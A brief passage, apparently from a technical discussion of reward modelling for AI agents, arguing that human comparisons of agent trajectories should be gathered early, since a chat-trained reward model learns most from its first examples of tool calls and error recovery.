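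The assumption of constant coefficients is doubtful when a reward model trained on chat is used to score agents. The first comparisons of real trajectories it trains on may improve it far more than later ones, because they are its first examples of tool calls and recovery from errors. It therefore makes sense to do the first round of labelling early, after a short training run has shown which trajectories the reward model favours but before the policy produces mostly those.
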